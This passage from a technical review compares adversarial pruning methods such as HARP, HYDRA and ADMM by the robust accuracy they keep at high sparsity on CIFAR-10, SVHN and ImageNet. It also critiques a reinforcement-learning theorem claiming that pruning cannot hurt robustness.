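At 90 per cent sparsity the choice of method makes little difference, since all five methods with a dense baseline keep at least 92 per cent of that baseline's robust accuracy. At 99 per cent sparsity they keep between 59 and 92 per cent. HARP's accuracy hardly changes between the two levels. The benchmark's other two methods, which search for a good subnetwork before training, reached 31.4 and 15.2 per cent robust accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity.

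Retention favours methods that start from a less robust dense network. ADMM has the highest retention at 90 per cent sparsity, but its dense network was five points less robust than HARP's, and three other methods produced more robust pruned networks.

On VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity, HARP kept 93 per cent of its robust accuracy, HYDRA 83, ADMM 75, MAD 64 and PwoA 34. PwoA had already lost a third of its robust accuracy at 90 per cent sparsity. FlyingBird had a robust accuracy of 40.5 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, just behind HARP's 42.0.

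Results on SVHN are less regular. On VGG-16, HARP's robust accuracy fell from 44.6 to 44.4 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity, and HYDRA's fell from 45.7 to 40.3. FlyingBird reached 48.8, more than any dense VGG-16 in the benchmark. On ResNet-18, HARP and HYDRA held steady up to 95 per cent sparsity and then fell by 11 points to about 34 per cent, while FlyingBird, RobustBird and TwinRep stayed between 41.8 and 43.4. Some of this variation is probably chance, because the benchmark has only one network for each combination. For example, FlyingBird's ResNet-18 scored 39.8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity and 47.4 at 95.

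HARP's retention of 92 per cent on ResNet-18 may also be misleading. The benchmark lists a dense network for HARP with 81.3 per cent clean accuracy, but the pruned networks have 83.1 to 83.4 per cent. When Zhao and Wressnegger pruned that dense network to 99 per cent sparsity themselves, clean accuracy fell to 77.9 per cent. The benchmark's dense and pruned networks may therefore have been trained differently, which strongly affects retention. The next table gives Zhao and Wressnegger's own AutoAttack results for HARP on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of adversarial training.

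| Network and training | Dense | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 45.30 | 45.58 (101%) | 34.32 (76%) |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.48 | 45.53 (92%) | 32.32 (65%) |
| ResNet-18, MART | 46.39 | 44.89 (97%) | 34.95 (75%) |
| VGG-16, PGD | 42.12 | 42.48 (101%) | 32.16 (76%) |
| VGG-16, TRADES | 45.09 | 42.65 (95%) | 29.21 (65%) |
| VGG-16, MART | 42.20 | 42.20 (100%) | 31.74 (75%) |

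The dense ResNet-18s differ by up to 4.2 points in robust accuracy, but at 99 per cent sparsity they are all within 0.7 points of each other. So at that sparsity HARP retains between 92 and 101 per cent of the dense network's robust accuracy, depending mostly on how high that accuracy was. At 99.9 per cent sparsity, the networks trained with TRADES are the least robust, although they were the most robust before pruning.

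### One weight in a thousand

A VGG-16 at 99.9 per cent sparsity has about 15,300 weights left. Zhao and Wressnegger compared four methods at this level. The table shows their AutoAttack results with standard adversarial training. The dense column doesn't apply to BCS-P, which trains a sparse network from the start.

| Network and dataset | Dense | ADMM | HYDRA | BCS-P | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
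| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 45.30 | 18.80 | 23.97 | 12.03 | 34.32 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 42.12 | 16.29 | 19.74 | 10.00 | 32.16 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 43.56 | 10.00 | 16.49 | 10.00 | 34.31 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.59 | 10.00 | 11.99 | 10.00 | 32.47 |

A score of 10 per cent is no better than guessing, even on SVHN, because the SVHN figures are balanced accuracies. ADMM and BCS-P both collapse on SVHN, and HYDRA nearly collapses on VGG-16. A large part of the reason is that these methods prune every layer by the same or almost the same fraction, which removes nearly all the weights in the first layer.

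Retention at this level overstates how much robustness survives, because chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10 per cent. A ResNet-18 that had collapsed completely would still retain 22 per cent of the dense network's 45.30 per cent robust accuracy. With 10 points subtracted from both the dense and pruned scores, HARP retains 69 per cent, HYDRA 40 and ADMM 25.

HARP's network is also much less accurate on unperturbed images than the network it was pruned from. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.9 to 63.8 per cent. The 100 passes of fine-tuning recovered some clean accuracy but, according to Zhao and Wressnegger, no longer improved robustness. On SVHN, clean accuracy fell less, from 91.9 to 81.6 per cent.

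Pruning appears to reduce robust accuracy less when the attack used to measure it is weak. With TRADES, HARP's ResNet-18 at 99.9 per cent sparsity retains 70 per cent of the dense network's robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, but 65 per cent under AutoAttack. The choice of attack matters less at lower sparsity. Sehwag and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a VGG-16 that HYDRA had pruned to 95 per cent sparsity and found 44.8 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 48.3 per cent for the dense network. The pruned network therefore retained 93 per cent of the dense network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 94 per cent under PGD.

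### Network size and the difficulty of the task

A network with more capacity than its task requires should lose less accuracy when it shrinks. Sehwag and colleagues tested a network with little spare capacity, a VGG-4 with only 460,000 weights, by training sparse versions of it from scratch. At 75 per cent sparsity, the network reached 92 per cent of the full network's clean accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it reached only 74 per cent of the full network's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 79 per cent at 2/255. Larger networks lost robust accuracy more slowly, but still faster than they lost clean accuracy.

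HYDRA's results also suggest that wider networks lose less robust accuracy when pruned. Sehwag and colleagues report that pruning 90 per cent of a WideResNet-28-10 lowered robust accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the narrower WideResNet-28-4. The 1.4 seems to be a mistake, since it matches HYDRA's lead over magnitude pruning in their results table. The same row shows the WideResNet-28-4 falling from 57.2 to 55.2 per cent, a loss of 2.0 points, which makes the difference between the two networks even larger.

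The 0.3-point loss is less surprising given how many weights remain. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million weights, so at 90 per cent sparsity it keeps about 3.6 million, more than half as many as a full WideResNet-28-4 has. The loss was also measured with PGD. In AutoAttack tests by MAD's developers, a different WideResNet-28-10 lost 1.9 points at the same sparsity, about as much as their ResNet-18, so the 0.3-point figure is weak evidence on its own.

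Capacity depends on architecture as well as the number of weights, however. At 99 per cent sparsity, HYDRA's WideResNet-28-4 has 61,000 weights and 47.3 per cent robust accuracy under PGD. Its VGG-16 at 95 per cent sparsity has 765,000 weights and only slightly higher robust accuracy, at 48.7 per cent. Sparsity levels are therefore not directly comparable across architectures.

ImageNet is much harder. The ResNet-50 that Zhao and Wressnegger pruned started with only 28.79 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack, even at the smaller budget of 4/255.

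| Method | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 11.01 (38%) | 3.69 (13%) |
| HYDRA | 19.88 (69%) | 10.09 (35%) |
| HARP | 22.57 (78%) | 11.24 (39%) |

HARP's clean accuracy fell from 60.3 per cent to 55.2 and then 34.6. At 90 per cent sparsity the ResNet-50 has 2.55 million weights, yet it retains about the same share of its robustness as a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 with 15,300. Retaining robustness evidently takes far more weights when a network has to distinguish a thousand classes in larger photographs.

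Most of the loss in robust accuracy seems to occur above 95 per cent sparsity. In Piras and colleagues' benchmark, HARP scored 23.4 per cent on ImageNet at 90 per cent sparsity, 22.9 at 95 and 12.6 at 99. S2AP adds a few points, but the pattern is the same. Some of the loss may come from the shortened training on ImageNet, where HARP had only 5 passes to find its mask. There is even less evidence from outside image classification, and Piras and colleagues describe adversarial pruning for language processing as "rather unexplored".

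### Claims that pruning makes networks more robust

Some pruned networks are more robust than the dense ones they came from. On SVHN, HYDRA raised a WideResNet-28-4's robust accuracy under PGD from 60.1 to 62.8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity. HARP's ResNet-18 in the benchmark went from 42.1 to 46.0 per cent under AutoAttack at 95 per cent sparsity. Gains on CIFAR-10 are smaller. HYDRA's VGG-16 gained one point at 90 per cent sparsity, and HARP's gains of 0.3 and 0.4 points with PGD training at 99 per cent sparsity are about as large as their standard deviations.

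Gains in robust accuracy measured with PGD can disappear under AutoAttack. On SVHN with TRADES, a ResNet-18 pruned by HARP to 99 per cent sparsity had robust accuracy 0.7 points higher than the dense network under PGD, but 5.7 points lower under AutoAttack.

Even a real gain may come from the extra training that a pruned network gets. Sehwag and colleagues pruned a convolutional network trained with CROWN-IBP to six sparsities between 10 and 90 per cent, and certified accuracy rose from 45.5 per cent to between 45.9 and 46.1 per cent at all six. If removing weights had caused the improvement, removing nine times as many should have made some difference. Extra training is the simpler explanation, and giving the dense network the same extra training would test it. The gain may also be noise, since another table in the same paper gives 47.0 per cent for what appears to be the same network at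 90 per cent sparsity.

A stronger claim comes from reinforcement learning, where a network called a policy chooses actions from observations and learns from rewards. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, consider an attacker who alters what the policy observes by at most ε at each step, while the real environment stays as it is. Let V be the total reward the policy can expect without an attack, with later rewards counting for less, and Ṽ the same total under the strongest attack. For activation functions that don't amplify their inputs, the theorem limits the difference in any state s:

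$$\max_s\left\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\right\} \le \alpha\, c\, \varepsilon\, \tilde L, \qquad \tilde L = \prod_l \min\left\{\|W_l\|_F,\; \sqrt{\|W_l\|_1\,\|W_l\|_\infty}\right\}$$

Here α depends on the rewards and c on how random the actions are. The matrix W_l contains the weights of layer l. For a matrix W, ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum. Setting a weight to zero can't increase either norm, so pruning can't increase the limit on the right-hand side.

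The proof covers pruning one weight while all the others stay fixed. It also requires a policy that either picks from a list of actions with softmax probabilities or adds Gaussian noise of constant size to its chosen action. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that any training after pruning can make the weights larger and raise the limit again.

Pruning can't raise the upper limit L̃, but it can increase the actual damage from an attack. Suppose two hidden units both copy the input x, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so an attacker can't affect it. Removing one of the two output weights makes the output equal to x, which the attacker controls directly, even though L̃ falls from 2 to 1.41. The norm argument also applies to image classifiers, yet their robust accuracy clearly falls at high sparsity.

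The limit is also extremely loose. With the settings Pedley and colleagues used for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it is about 5,900 L̃ times the largest possible reward for a single step. No attack could cause a loss of more than 200 times that reward, so the limit is useful only if L̃ is below about 0.03. A small gap between V and Ṽ also doesn't guarantee good performance under attack. A policy with every weight removed is perfectly robust in this sense because it ignores its observations, but it is useless.

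Pedley and colleagues account for that trade-off in a further theorem, which adds a term for the performance lost to pruning. In their experiments, they gradually pruned small policy networks during training on three simulated robots and attacked them in four ways. On Hopper, robustness improved until about 40 per cent sparsity, after which ordinary performance declined. On HalfCheetah, ordinary performance was maintained until about 70 per cent sparsity. On Walker2d, robustness improved at first but collapsed beyond 50 per cent.

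At the best sparsity for each robot, magnitude pruning raised average reward under attack by 23 to 26 per cent compared with the unpruned policy. These averages are probably too favourable, because Pedley and colleagues chose the best sparsity using the same performance scores they reported. Their text also puts HalfCheetah's best sparsity at 50 to 70 per cent, while their table gives 90 per cent for magnitude pruning. In their table of worst runs, seven of the twelve combinations of robot and pruning method fall below the unpruned baseline, and magnitude pruning on Walker2d reaches only 53 per cent of that baseline. This conflicts with their claim that the gains don't depend on lucky training runs. Moderate pruning may well help some policies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

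### The distance to the most robust networks

The dense networks in the pruning literature are far from the best available. RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, ranks a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, with 93.7 per cent clean and 73.7 per cent robust accuracy. The record is fairly old. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists this network first, and the 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard all date from 2024 or earlier.

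None of the pruned networks compared here started from a model near the top of the leaderboard. The ResNet-18s that Piras and colleagues list as starting points are 24 to 30 percentage points less robust than the top model. The WideResNet-34-10 used to test PwoA had 52.6 per cent robust accuracy, 21 points below the top model.

The most closely related method is MeanSparse, which is second on the leaderboard. It takes the leading network and adds an operation that makes its features sparser, without removing any weights. This appears to raise robust accuracy to 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, but accuracy is 73.1 per cent under an attack adapted to the operation, slightly below that of the unmodified network.

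A better starting network probably helps, but only part of its lead survives pruning. HYDRA's dense VGG-16, when trained with extra images and newer adversarial training, had 51.9 per cent robust accuracy under PGD, against 44.2 per cent for the one used in the comparison with ADMM. This lead of 7.7 points shrank to 4.4 at 90 per cent sparsity and 3.8 at 99 per cent.

A natural next experiment would be to prune one of the leading networks. The WideResNet-94-16 has about 366 million weights, so 99 per cent sparsity would leave about 3.7 million, well under the 11 million of a dense ResNet-18. The main obstacle is computation, because each pass of adversarial fine-tuning would be slow at that size and the network might need many of its 300 million synthetic training images again to stay robust.
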